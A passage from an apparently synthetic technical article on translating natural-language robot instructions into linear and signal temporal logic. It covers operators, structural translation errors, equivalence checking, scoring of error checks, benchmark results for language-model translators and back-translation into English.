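# Checking machine translations of instructions into temporal logic before an agent acts on them

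## How an instruction becomes a formula an agent acts on

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how events unfold over time. Amir Pnueli proposed linear temporal logic, or LTL, in 1977 for verifying computer programs. Robotics researchers now use it to state what a robot must do, what it must avoid and in what order things must happen. Few people who give robots orders can write LTL, so one line of research uses a translator, a learned model that turns an English instruction into a formula. A planner, a conventional search program, then computes behaviour that satisfies the formula.

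If the translator makes a mistake, the planner acts on the wrong formula. Several checks can go between translation and planning: turning the formula back into English, showing the user example behaviours, translating the same instruction several times, holding back doubtful formulas, or asking the user a question. The errors each check can catch depend on how the logic works and what the check compares.

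### From a sentence to a plan

Take a household robot and the instruction "Whenever the alarm sounds, go to the dock." The translator needs some basic facts, which logicians call atomic propositions: statements that are true or false at any given moment. Two are enough here. Let *a* mean "the alarm is sounding" and *d* mean "the robot is at the dock". A reasonable translation is

G(a → F d)

G means "at every moment", the arrow means "if … then", and F means "now or at some later moment". The whole formula means that at every moment, if the alarm is sounding, the robot is at the dock then or later. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) lists this pattern, in which a response must follow a request, among those useful for robots.

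The planner also needs a model of the house, which is a finite map of places and the moves between them, with each place labeled with the facts true there. In the usual procedure, described by Tumova and colleagues, an algorithm converts the formula into an automaton, a simple device that reads the facts moment by moment and records progress. The automaton for G(a → F d) needs only two states, "clear" and "pending". In "clear", no alarm still requires a dock visit. If the alarm sounds while the robot is away from the dock, the automaton moves to "pending", and it returns to "clear" when the robot reaches the dock. A run is acceptable if it visits "clear" infinitely often.

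The planner then combines the automaton with the map, so that each state records where the robot is and whether a visit is pending. It searches the graph of these states for a path into a loop that passes through "clear", and the actions along the path are the plan. Since the robot does not control the alarm, a practical planner treats the alarm as an opponent's move in a game and looks for a strategy that works no matter when the alarm sounds.

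This procedure never refers back to the English sentence. A robot that finishes three hours of vacuuming before it heads for the dock satisfies the formula, because F sets no deadline. So does a robot that parks on the dock on its first day and never moves again. If the translator misplaces a bracket and produces (G a) → F d, the formula requires a dock visit only if the alarm sounds at every moment. One moment of silence makes it true whatever the robot does, so the planner can leave the robot where it is when the alarm sounds and still prove its plan correct.

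Quartey (2026) writes in *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* that such a plan is correct relative to its specification, to the link between symbols and real objects, and to the model of what actions do. A plan can be correct in this sense even if the specification does not express the user's intent. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes the translation step as a bottleneck because the planner optimises for whatever task the formula describes.

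### The operators

Five operators cover most of what follows. In the examples, ¬ means "not".

| Operator | Requirement | Household example |
|---|---|---|
| G φ, always | φ at every moment from now on | G ¬stairs: the robot is never on the stairs |
| F φ, eventually | φ now or at some later moment | F d: the robot gets to the dock at some point |
| X φ, next | φ at the next moment | G(kitchen → X hall): one moment after being in the kitchen, the robot is in the hall |
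| φ U ψ, until | ψ now or later, and φ at every moment before that | ¬kitchen U dry: the robot stays out of the kitchen until the floor is dry, and the floor does dry |
| φ W ψ, weak until | As for U, except that ψ may never come, in which case φ holds for ever | ¬kitchen W dry: the robot stays out of the kitchen unless and until the floor is dry |

Next and until are the two basic operators. A sequence of moments satisfies X φ at position *i* if φ holds at position *i* + 1. It satisfies φ U ψ at position *i* if there is a position *j* ≥ *i* where ψ holds, and φ holds at every position from *i* up to but not including *j*. The other three operators can be defined from until. F φ is short for true U φ, G φ is short for ¬F ¬φ, and φ W ψ is short for (φ U ψ) or G φ.

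English doesn't make these distinctions clear. Someone who says "stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry" is probably not ordering the robot to make sure the floor dries, so W is the better translation. With U, the robot fails if the floor never dries, which gives it a reason to dry the floor itself if it has a mop.

The order of the symbols matters as much as the choice of symbols, and even specialists make mistakes with it. Tumova and colleagues, for example, use the clause ¬G epoxy in a formula for a robot that should avoid an epoxy floor. Read strictly, this clause requires only that the robot be off the epoxy at some moment. The clause that keeps the robot off the epoxy at all times is G ¬epoxy.

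Sequences are also easy to mistranslate. Quartey works through F(k ∧ F f), where *k* means the robot is at the kitchen, *f* means it is at the fridge, and ∧ means "and". This formula is looser than "go to the kitchen, then the fridge". It lets the robot be at both at the same moment, since F includes the present, and it allows extra fridge visits beforehand. Changing F f to X F f requires a later fridge visit but still allows an earlier one. To rule that out, the formula must also include the clause ¬f U k.

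### Traces and time

A trace is a sequence of states, each listing the facts true at that moment. A trace either satisfies or violates a formula. In standard LTL, traces are infinite, which suits a robot that patrols indefinitely. A mission that ends requires finite traces, and the same formula can have a different meaning on them.

Artale, Mazzullo and Ozaki (2022), in *First-order Temporal Logic on Finite Traces*, explain how the meaning of some formulas depends on whether traces are infinite or finite. On an infinite trace, F G kitchen means that the robot eventually stays in the kitchen forever, while G F kitchen means that it keeps coming back. On a finite trace, both mean that the robot is in the kitchen at the last moment. Because the last moment has no successor, there are also two versions of "next" on finite traces. Strong next is false at the last moment, and weak next is true.

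Whether a trace is finite or endless matters to anyone who judges a formula by looking at recorded behaviour. Quartey points out that a run that has been safe so far cannot establish that an endless run will always be safe. If a recording of the robot's morning is only the start of an endless run, it can neither confirm nor refute G(a → F d), because the robot may still go to the dock after the recording stops, or may ignore the next alarm. If the recording is the whole trace, the formula is either true or false. A check that uses traces has to specify which reading applies, and the translator and the planner have to use the same one.

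LTL counts moments and has no notion of seconds. Signal temporal logic, or STL, adds it. STL describes continuous signals such as position or battery charge. Its basic facts are thresholds, for example "the distance to the dock is at most half a metre", and its operators carry time intervals. With seconds as the unit:

- F[0,60] d puts the robot at the dock within a minute.
- G[0,600] (charge ≥ 20) keeps the battery at or above 20 per cent for ten minutes.
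- ¬kitchen U[0,300] dry keeps the robot out of the kitchen until the floor dries, which must happen within five minutes.

The alarm instruction with a one-minute deadline becomes G(a → F[0,60] d). Moving the interval to the front gives G[0,60](a → F d), which covers only alarms in the first minute and sets no deadline for responding to them.

### What a machine can compare

Two formulas are equivalent when exactly the same traces satisfy them, even if the formulas look different. For example, ¬F stairs is equivalent to G ¬stairs. A less obvious example is (p U q) W q, which is equivalent to p U q.

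A program can compare two formulas by comparing their automata, since it can't check infinitely many traces one by one. Duret-Lutz (2026) demonstrates the method in *Teaching LTL and ω-Automata with Spot*, using Spot, an open-source toolset for temporal logic. To find out whether every trace that satisfies a formula ψ also satisfies φ, the program negates φ, converts ¬φ and ψ into automata, combines the two into a product and looks for an accepting run. Any such run describes a trace that satisfies ψ but violates φ, so ψ implies φ if there is none. Running the test in both directions shows whether the formulas are equivalent. The search always ends because the product has finitely many states and, if it has an accepting run, it has one that consists of a finite path followed by a repeating loop.

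Duret-Lutz's example, G(p → F q) against G p → F q, has the same shape as the misplaced bracket above. In household terms, one trace that separates the two formulas starts with the alarm silent. The alarm then sounds while the robot is away from the dock, and from then on the robot never visits the dock. The formula with the misplaced bracket accepts this trace, and the correct one rejects it. A trace like this is often easier to judge than either formula.

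The computation these tests require can grow steeply with the length of the formula. Deciding whether any trace satisfies an LTL formula is PSPACE-complete, which means that no fast general method is known. *A traditional tree-style tableau for LTL* (2016) gives this result for infinite traces, and *A Symbolic Decision Procedure for Symbolic Alternating Finite Automata* (2016) gives it for finite ones. According to Tumova and colleagues, the automata are usually much smaller in practice than in the worst case.

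STL is harder because, as the same authors note, its verification problems are generally undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer every case. Experimenters often check for less than full equivalence. *SCP-NL2TL* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a checker that rewrites formulas into a standard form, allowing for reordered arguments and a few logical laws. Such a checker can miss an equivalence that its rules do not cover and count a correct formula as wrong.

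No algorithm compares a formula with a person's intent in this way. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which studies specifications for computer programs, models intent as the set of behaviours the user would accept. A formula is correct if it allows exactly those behaviours. This definition is precise, but a solver would need both the formula and the set as input, and only the user knows the set. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) also concludes that the user is the only authority on whether a specification is right.

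Users cannot simply confirm that the formula is correct either. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) assumes that a non-expert can say whether a particular trace is acceptable, but not whether a whole formula matches what they want.

A formula can be too permissive, like (G a) → F d, which admits behaviour the user would reject. It can also be too strict, like G(a → X d), which requires the robot to be at the dock one moment after the alarm and so rules out a robot that needs several moments to cross the house. Researchers use conflicting terms for these faults. Dai and colleagues call a formula "sound" if it admits only intended behaviour and "complete" if it admits all of it, while Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.

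### Intent, wording and formula

What the user wants, what the user wrote, and what the formula requires can all differ. Suppose a robot's owner wants it to reach the dock within a minute and stay there until the alarm stops, but writes only "Whenever the alarm sounds, go to the dock." The formula G(a → F d) is a fair translation of that sentence, but it omits the time limit and the requirement to stay. In the bracket error, by contrast, the wording was adequate and the translator departed from it.

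The same wording can also have several meanings. Lahiri gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers, which could mean keeping one copy of each number or deleting every number that appears more than once. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a translator into STL that ignores such ambiguity may produce a formula that misses the intended requirement.

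The checks differ in which of these gaps they can expose.

| Check | What it compares | Gap it can expose | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model compares an English rendering of the formula with the instruction | Formula and wording | Wording to formula | Anything the user left unsaid |
| The user reads the rendering | Formula and intent | Both | Differences the rendering blurs or the user overlooks |
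| The user accepts or rejects traces | Formula and intent | Both | Differences that show only on other traces |
| Several translations of one instruction | Formulas with one another | Neither directly; disagreement is a sign of trouble in either | A mistake the translator repeats |
| A question to the user | Possible readings and intent | Intent to wording | Readings that nobody thought to offer |

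One form of round-trip check compares the original instruction with a rendering, which is English text produced from the formula alone. An agreement check compares repeated translations of the instruction. Abstention means withholding a formula from the planner, based on a score from one of the other checks.

They all mostly take the basic facts for granted. *Verifiable Natural Language to Linear Temporal Logic Translation* (English, Walker and colleagues, 2025) separates the arrangement of operators from grounding, the step that ties a symbol such as *d* to a condition in the robot's world. A structural error, meaning a wrong operator, connective, scope, nesting or order, can occur even when every fact is correctly grounded, and a correctly structured formula is still wrong if *d* refers to the wrong dock.

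### How to score a check

To evaluate a check, researchers run the translator on benchmark instructions that come with reference formulas. They usually count a translation as wrong if it is not equivalent to the reference. Testing on a few traces is a weaker standard. English and colleagues supply one satisfying and one violating trace per formula. For G(a → F d), the pair could be "alarm, then dock" and "alarm, then no dock". The formula F d also accepts the first trace and rejects the second, but it requires a dock visit even if no alarm ever sounds.

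The reference formula is only a proxy for what the instruction's writer meant. Wang and colleagues report that 114 instructions in their benchmark have conflicting reference formulas, so a translation can match one defensible reading and still count as an error.

Most checks give each formula a suspicion score and use a threshold to choose which formulas go to the planner. Suppose a translator produces ten formulas. Six are right, with scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20, 0.50 and 0.60. Four are wrong, with scores of 0.10, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. The check flags every formula that scores above 0.35.

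| Measure | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | What share of the wrong formulas does the check flag? | 3 of 4, 75% |
| False-alarm rate | What share of the right formulas does it flag? | 2 of 6, 33% |
| False-acceptance rate | What share of the wrong formulas does it let through? | 1 of 4, 25% |
| Acceptance rate | What share of all formulas reaches the planner? | 5 of 10, 50% |
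| Error among accepted formulas | What share of the formulas that reach the planner is wrong? | 1 of 5, 20% |

The joint risk is the share of all submitted instructions whose formulas are accepted but wrong. Here it is one in ten, or 10 per cent. This measure matters when someone sets the threshold to meet a fixed limit.

Unlike these figures, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not change with the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong formula has a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one, with a tie counting as half. Four wrong and six right formulas make 24 pairs. The wrong formulas scoring 0.90 and 0.70 each outscore all six right ones, the one at 0.55 outscores five, and the one at 0.10 outscores one and ties with two, which counts as two points. The total is 6 + 6 + 5 + 2 = 19 out of 24, an AUROC of 0.79. An uninformative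 score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1.

A check's results also depend on the translator whose output it checks. Wang and colleagues report error rates of about 2 per cent for a fine-tuned translator and 48 per cent for GPT-5.2, a general-purpose model prompted with twenty examples. The check from the example catches 75 per cent of wrong formulas and flags 33 per cent of correct ones. With the fine-tuned translator, fewer than 1 in 100 of the formulas it accepts would be wrong, but about 96 per cent of those it flags would be correct, and a user who has to review them may soon stop looking. With GPT-5.2, about a quarter of the formulas that reach the planner would be wrong.

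## Structural errors and new combinations of operators

Translators differ in both the number and kinds of mistakes they make. A structural error, such as the misplaced bracket in (G a) → F d, combines the right facts incorrectly.

### Other ways for a formula to be wrong

With a one-minute deadline, the correct STL formula for the alarm instruction is G(a → F[0,60] d). A translator can get it wrong in at least four ways.

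| Fault | Formula produced | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Structural error | G[0,60](a → F d) | The time interval is on the wrong operator |
| Wrong proposition | G(b → F[0,60] d) | *b* means "the doorbell is ringing" |
| Wrong number | G(a → F[0,1] d) | The translator wrote one second for one minute |
| Bad grounding | G(a → F[0,60] d) | *d* refers to the dock in the garage, but the user meant the one in the hall |

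*ReasonSTL* (2026), a study of translation into STL, also lists thresholds and time intervals separately from Boolean structure and temporal operators. Many requirements need arithmetic, such as a unit conversion, before the translator can write the formula.

A grounding error does not change the structure of the formula. *Grounding Complex Natural Language Commands for Temporal Tasks in Unseen Environments* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes Lang2LTL, a system for navigation commands. If the map contains two landmarks that fit the description equally well, such as two Starbucks cafés, Lang2LTL picks one at random, and the formula has the same structure either way.

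Real ambiguity comes from the instruction, not from a mistake by the translator. "Go to the dock and beep when the alarm sounds" could mean one trip to the dock plus a beep at every alarm, F d ∧ G(a → beep), or both a trip and a beep at every alarm, G(a → (F d ∧ beep)). The method in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* keeps several grammatical analyses of such a sentence and returns a formula for each. If the formulas are equivalent, it returns only one.

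Quansah, Rivas Perea and Bonnah (2026) used *VERIFY*, a dataset of more than 200,000 formulas with English descriptions from 13 fields, and sorted 100 wrong formulas from a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters by their main fault. Wrong scope or nesting accounted for 41 and a wrong temporal operator for 28, so at least 69 were structural. Another 17 had missing or invented propositions, 9 did not fit the definitions supplied with the sentence, and 5 were not valid formulas. Structural errors made up a larger share, about 95 per cent, of GPT-5.2's errors on the simplest LTL instructions that Wang and colleagues gave it.

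Quansah and colleagues give (G(p → q)) U r as an example of a scope error, where the right formula is G(p → (q U r)). Suppose the instruction is "Whenever the alarm sounds, keep the light on until someone resets it." The right formula requires the light to stay on from each alarm until a reset. A reset at the first moment satisfies the wrong formula, even if the robot never switches on the light. If there is no reset at the first moment, the light must be on during every alarm, but it may go off as soon as the alarm stops, even if nobody has reset it.

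In *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), which tests requirements from several fields, general-purpose models failed mainly because of proposition names rather than structure. They used names that did not match the supplied ones, or invented new ones. The mix of structural and naming errors depends partly on how much of the work on propositions the experimenter has done for the translator.

### Five pairs of formulas

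Each pair below contains a correct formula and a structurally wrong one. As before, *a* means the alarm is sounding, *d* means the robot is at the dock, and *k* means it is in the kitchen. The new letters are *h*, which means the robot is at the charger (a different place from the dock), and *y*, which means the floor is dry.

| Pair | Instruction | Right | Wrong | The wrong formula is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
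| A: scope | Whenever the alarm sounds, go to the dock | G(a → F d) | (G a) → F d | too permissive |
| B: connective | Whenever the alarm sounds, go to the dock | G(a → F d) | G(a ∧ F d) | too strict |
| C: order | Go to the charger, then the dock | F(h ∧ F d) | F h ∧ F d | too permissive |
| D: until | Stay out of the kitchen until the floor is dry | ¬k W y | ¬k U y | too strict |
| E: composition | Whenever the alarm sounds, visit the charger and then the dock, staying out of the kitchen until you have done both | G(a → (¬k U (h ∧ (¬k U d)))) | G(a → (F(h ∧ F d) ∧ (¬k U d))) | too permissive |

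**A.** One quiet moment satisfies the wrong formula, so the robot can ignore every alarm.

**B.** Replacing "if … then" with "and" turns the alarm from a condition into a goal. The wrong formula requires the alarm to sound at every moment and the robot to keep returning to the dock. If the robot cannot control the alarm, the planner reports that the task is impossible. If the alarm is the robot's own siren, the robot sounds it continuously.

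**C.** The wrong formula requires both visits but doesn't specify their order, so a robot that starts near the dock can go there first and finish at the charger. Lang2LTL's catalogue of patterns lists the correct formula as "Sequence Visit" and the wrong one as "Visit".

**D.** The wrong formula also requires the floor to become dry. If the robot cannot guarantee that, a cautious planner rejects the whole instruction, including the part that would have kept the robot out of the kitchen. Quansah and colleagues found that their model often wrote U instead of W, and they note that the English "until" can mean either. The instruction in pair D is therefore close to ambiguous, although W is the more likely reading.

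**E.** Each clause of the wrong formula looks right. F(h ∧ F d) is the correct formula for "charger, then dock", and ¬k U d is a fair translation of "stay out of the kitchen until you reach the dock". But *d* occurs in both clauses, and the formula doesn't require both occurrences to refer to the same visit to the dock. Suppose the alarm sounds once, while the robot is in the hall, and the shortest way to the charger leads through the kitchen. The robot can touch the dock, which ends the ban on the kitchen, then go through the kitchen to the charger and return to the dock. The wrong formula accepts this route, but the right one rejects it because the robot enters the kitchen before reaching the charger.

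The difference in pair E affects the plan only if the planner can assume that no second alarm will sound during the trip. If an alarm might sound at any time, the robot must stay out of the kitchen permanently under both formulas, because an alarm that sounds while the robot is there immediately violates them.

In pairs B and D, every trace that satisfies the wrong formula also satisfies the right one. Any plan the planner finds will therefore do what the user asked, but it may also do unwanted things, and the planner may find no plan. In pairs A, C and E, the planner can produce a plan that breaks the instruction and give no warning.

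### What makes an instruction new

A novel composition is an instruction that combines familiar operators in an arrangement absent from the translator's training data and prompt examples. The instruction in pair E is a novel composition for a translator that has been trained on "whenever" rules, sequences and "until" restrictions, but never on all three together. Researchers often report that a translator "generalizes" when they have tested it on something easier than novel compositions, so it helps to distinguish the ways a test instruction can differ from the examples the translator has seen.

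| What changes | In the training data | In the test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Whenever the alarm sounds, go to the dock | Each time the alarm goes off, head for the dock |
| Vocabulary | Whenever the alarm sounds, go to the dock | Whenever the doorbell rings, go to the porch |
| Number of propositions | Visit the charger and the dock in any order | Visit the charger, the dock and the lab in any order |
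| Depth of nesting | Charger, then dock | Charger, then dock, then lab |
| Template | Visits, sequences and "whenever" rules | Visit the dock exactly three times |
| Composition | "Whenever", "then" and "until" in separate instructions | The instruction in pair E |

A template is a formula pattern with fixed operators and blanks for the propositions. Adding a third place, the lab (*l*), to an any-order visit gives F h ∧ F d ∧ F l, which has more propositions but no deeper nesting. Adding the lab to a sequence gives F(h ∧ F(d ∧ F l)), which has more propositions and deeper nesting. A novel composition needs only parts that appear in the training data, but a held-out template can also require parts that don't, such as a way to count visits.

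Liu and colleagues defined several of these tests formally. To check whether two formulas share a structure, they replace the propositions with placeholders in a standard order and see whether the resulting skeletons are equivalent. In their "utterance holdout", only the sentences are new. In the "formula holdout", the skeletons are new but come from templates in the training data, for example with more places to visit. In the "type holdout", whole templates are missing from the training data. The type holdout comes closest to testing novel composition, although it mixes new arrangements with new ideas.

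No list of templates can cover every composition. As *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (2026) notes, temporal patterns can nest to any depth. Outsiders also cannot search a commercial model's training data, so they cannot prove that an arrangement is new to the model.

### Early tests, 2022–2023

Hahn, Tillman and colleagues (2022) ran one of the first experiments of this kind in *Formal Specifications from Natural Language*. They fine-tuned T5, an open language model with 220 million parameters, on two collections of English sentences paired with LTL formulas. One joined up to four standard patterns with "and", and the other consisted of hardware specifications that a grammar had turned into English.

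When training and test sentences came from the same collection, the model scored 100 per cent on the patterns and 87.9 per cent on the hardware specifications. A model trained on the patterns scored 3.12 per cent on the hardware specifications, and one trained on the hardware specifications scored 37.11 per cent on the patterns. New words lowered scores less. The models handled unfamiliar variable names, and a model whose training data had only one English wording for each operator still scored 53 per cent when the test added other wordings.

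The 3.12 per cent figure overstates the effect of structure alone, because the hardware specifications were also much longer and some exceeded the model's size limit. Hahn and colleagues also marked LTL output correct only if the whole sequence matched the reference, so an equivalent formula written differently would have been marked wrong.

Liu and colleagues separated the changes more carefully. They collected 1,156 commands covering 47 skeletons from 15 templates, and expanded them to 49,655 by permuting the propositions. All six translation models they tested did worse on held-out formulas than on new wordings, and worst on held-out types. The fine-tuned models, which had done best on new wordings, lost the most accuracy. On held-out types, only prompted GPT-3 and GPT-4 achieved meaningful accuracy, mostly on formulas that were short or shared parts with templates in the training data.

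The finished system reached 81.83 per cent in 21 cities whose landmarks were new to it. Because the formula structures were familiar, this figure measures how well the system handles new vocabulary.

For a demonstration on a four-legged robot, Liu and colleagues trained the translator on another 120,000 examples, made by joining pairs of known commands with "and" or "or". It then handled 52 of 58 commands correctly. Twelve of the 52 were impossible to carry out, such as an order to visit a place and never visit it, and the planner aborted them. The other six commands were mistranslated, and Liu and colleagues attribute such failures to compositions missing from the added training data. The system could handle "at least two" visits to the front desk combined with at most one to the staircase, but not "at least 4" visits with the same restriction. Each extra visit adds a layer of nesting in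 LTL. The wording also changed, from "in addition" to "additionally", so structure may not be the only cause.

Lang2LTL did much worse on requirements unlike its training data. In the tests in *NeuroNL2LTL*, it produced an equivalent formula for only 2.1 per cent of them. It wrote simple sequences of goals, like those in navigation commands, where the requirements called for nested conditions. GPT-4o reached 14.7 per cent with five examples in the prompt, and the paper's own system reached 27.8 per cent. Grounding errors, as well as structural ones, lowered these scores.

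### High scores on familiar templates

VLTL-Bench, a benchmark by English and colleagues, contains thousands of instructions for a warehouse, a search-and-rescue mission and traffic lights. All of them come from 43 templates, 36 of which derive from an earlier benchmark. When the experimenters marked the propositions in each sentence in advance, a fine-tuned T5 model scored 100 per cent for correct translation in all three settings. GPT-4.1-mini scored between 88 and 92 per cent with one prompting method and between 37 and 42 per cent with another.

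The benchmark fills the same templates with different words, so the perfect score shows that T5 can handle new vocabulary in familiar structures. The score is not evidence about pair E. Even new vocabulary causes errors when the system has to connect it to the robot's world. *GinSign* (2025) reports that NL2TL, which is built on this T5 model, got the operator structure right in 95 to 99 per cent of cases but the fully grounded formula right in only 46 to 60 per cent.

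### Benchmarks that vary the structure

For *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark to fill this gap. They used the Spot toolset to generate random formulas, kept 897 that were satisfiable, non-trivial and not equivalent to one another, and added 578 rewritten versions. They then used fixed rules to turn each formula into a literal English sentence and had three language models each paraphrase it, which gave 5,900 sentence–formula pairs. The deepest formulas nest nine temporal operators, compared with three in the correct formula of pair E.

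Bayat and colleagues gave five general-purpose models these sentences, with the propositions already marked, and used Spot to test the answers for equivalence. They also tested the models on the requirements behind VLTL-Bench.

| Model | Varied structures, no examples | Varied structures, with examples | VLTL-Bench, no examples | VLTL-Bench, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 67.7% | 69.0% | 69.1% | 76.2% |
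| GPT-5.5 | 62.8% | 66.8% | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.0% | 59.4% | 71.4% | 73.8% |
| Mistral Medium | 51.3% | 53.5% | 61.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.5% | 46.7% | 66.7% | 69.1% |

The best model got about a third of the varied structures wrong, and six worked examples in the prompt helped little. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 are the newest models in any of these benchmarks. Stronger models released since then may make fewer mistakes.

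Much newer models score only around 70 per cent on templates where a fine-tuned T5 scored 100. One likely reason is that conventions for translating "if" differ. In an example that English and colleagues print, the sentence is a plain "if … then" statement about consecutive steps, yet the reference formula begins with G, as if the sentence had said "whenever". Bayat and colleagues' prompt includes an "if" sentence whose formula has no outer G. Fine-tuning teaches a model the conventions of one benchmark, which a general-purpose model has to guess. Some of the structural errors in these tables are therefore disagreements about how to read "if". The comparison is also small, since VLTL-Bench has only 42 distinct formulas and the difference between 69.1 and 76.2 per cent amounts to three of them.

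Bayat and colleagues also measured which features of a formula are associated with failed translations. They fitted a statistical model to each translator's results to estimate the effect of each feature with the others held fixed. An increase of one standard deviation in the size of the formula's automaton cut the odds of a correct translation by slightly more than half. The same increase cut the odds by about 35 per cent for formula size and 23 per cent for nesting depth, but only 9 per cent for the length of the English sentence. The complexity of the behaviour a sentence describes thus affects the difficulty of translation more than the sentence's length does.

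The English sentences also caused errors. Bayat and colleagues inspected every paraphrase that no model had translated correctly and rewrote those that needed it, which made up 29.3 per cent of all paraphrases. This raised the average score by about 9 to 11 percentage points. Random formulas also produce instructions that few people would give. When the researchers turned suitable formulas into commands for a vehicle moving between coloured regions, Claude Opus 4.7 translated only 48.4 per cent correctly, although this test also required it to interpret the regions and actions. The planner found a controller for 97.3 per cent of the correct translations it could handle, and every controller satisfied its formula.

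*Syntax Is Easy, Semantics Is Hard* (Danso, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, the newest of them Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 141 human-written sentences from textbooks and 306 from a study of human misconceptions about LTL. Each sentence came with its propositions defined. Averaged over all models and prompts, 24.4 per cent of the formulas were equivalent to the reference, and only about half were valid LTL. The main fault was misplaced scope. Claude Sonnet achieved the best result, 72.1 per cent, with a prompt that presented the task as completing a Python program.

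Danso and colleagues then gave a newer model, Claude 4.5, 56 security requirements from *VERIFY*, such as when a user must log in again. With the propositions supplied, it scored between 37.5 and 59.38 per cent, depending on the prompt. These rates are probably too high, because the scoring leaves out formulas that are malformed or use the wrong propositions. The top score corresponds to 19 out of 32, so many of the 56 requirements seem to have been left out. Scope errors were again the most common.

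### Nested requirements from spacecraft

*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest contrast between facts and structure, using 112 requirements collected for two spacecraft systems. GPT-4o, an older model, recovered 98.5 per cent of the atomic propositions without any examples, but it translated only 49 requirements correctly. Of the 112 requirements, 63.2 per cent have at least two layers of nesting, compared with 9.8 per cent in the paper's comparison set of academic benchmarks.

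In one of their examples, a navigation system in a certain mode "will be set" to one of four kinds of computation. GPT-4o left out F, so its formula requires the setting to change the instant the mode begins, while the reference formula allows a delay.

Another example is less clear-cut. The spacecraft must average the angles from two navigation modules unless it switches to a single module or regains its GPS signal. GPT-4o wrote a formula of the form G((dual ∧ ¬single ∧ ¬gps) → average), which Ma and colleagues count as a structural error. The reference is G(dual → (average U (single ∨ gps))), where ∨ means "or". But U also requires the switch or the GPS signal to come eventually, which "unless" does not imply, so the reference has the same fault as the wrong formula in pair D. If W replaces U, and dual mode always lasts until the switch to a single module, the two formulas are equivalent.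 A count such as 49 out of 112 depends on reference formulas, which experts can also get wrong.

In Ma and colleagues' system, Req2LTL, the language model first builds a tree, which fixed rules then convert into LTL. To build the tree, the model identifies the outermost condition, such as "in navigation valid mode", then splits the rest of the sentence into smaller clauses until each one states a single fact. With GPT-4o, this raised accuracy to 88.4 per cent. Accuracy fell to 65.2 per cent when the researchers removed the tree, and to 58.9 per cent when they kept the tree but asked the model for all of it in a single step. They designed the tree format around the layered style of industrial requirements, so the gain may be smaller for everyday instructions.

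Other researchers have also found that imposing a formula's structure on the translator helps. The Python prompt that worked best for Danso and colleagues makes the model assemble the formula as a tree. Liu and colleagues improved T5 on held-out formulas and types by blocking any symbol that would break the grammar. The translator in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* starts with a single empty position and chooses a symbol for each open position, from the outermost operator inwards, so any formula it completes is well formed. It is trained on these individual choices, so a new composition may require only choices seen in training. However, all five wrong formulas in pairs A to E are well formed, so well-formedness alone does not prevent structural errors.

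## Translating the formula back into English

Someone who cannot read (G a) → F d can still read an English version of it and notice that it differs from the instruction. The check works only if the renderer, the program that writes the English, preserves the formula's meaning, including any mistakes.

### From syntax tree to sentence

A program first parses the formula into a syntax tree, in which every operator is a node and the formulas it applies to hang below it. For G(a → F d), the top node is G. Below it is the arrow, with *a* on its left branch and F on its right branch, and *d* hangs below F. The renderer works upwards from the bottom:

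1. *a* becomes "the alarm is sounding" and *d* becomes "the robot is at the dock".
2. F adds "then or later" to the clause about the dock.
3. The arrow joins the two clauses with "if".
4. G puts "at every moment" in front of the result.

The result is "At every moment, if the alarm is sounding, then the robot is at the dock at that moment or later." In (G a) → F d, the arrow is the main operator and G applies only to *a*, so the same rules give "If the alarm is sounding at every moment, then the robot is at the dock now or later."

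Fixed rules like these existed before they were used to check translations. Hahn and colleagues turned hardware specifications into English with a grammar that has the same structure as the logic. *NeuroNL2LTL* gives one phrase for each operator, such as "always" for G and "weakly until" for W. Its software turned 15 million formulas into this text and back without changing the meaning of any.

The printed rules have no brackets, however, so different formulas can produce the same text. Both G(p ∧ q) and (G p) ∧ q become "always, p and q", although the second requires *q* only at the first moment. The software presumably marks the grouping in a way the printed rules omit, since it would otherwise have failed its own test. A renderer whose output people will read must also mark the grouping, with brackets, numbered clauses or indentation.

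Templates produce predictable but stiff text, and few users will know what "weakly until" means. *NeuroNL2LTL* therefore passes the template text to a trained model, which rewrites it in the vocabulary of the user's field. Many systems instead use a language model for the whole translation. The text reads better, but the model can drop a condition, merge two clauses or choose an ambiguous word.

Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, give an example of the last problem from Java. The requirement was that after an insertion into a list, the value at the chosen position is the inserted element. One candidate formalization tested this in a way that fails when the element is null, Java's marker for "no object". The model described this test only as checking that the two elements are equal, and the model that compared the description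 with the requirement gave it a perfect score. Another candidate used "less than the size" of the list where it needed "at most". That mistake can be expressed in ordinary English, so it appeared in the description and lowered the score to 0.525.

### Explaining fragments

*nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) presents an early tool in which a language model translates a sentence into LTL and lists which fragment of the sentence became which fragment of the formula. For example, "do not hold at the same time" appears next to ¬(g0 ∧ g1). The user can add, delete or change these pairs and run the translation again.

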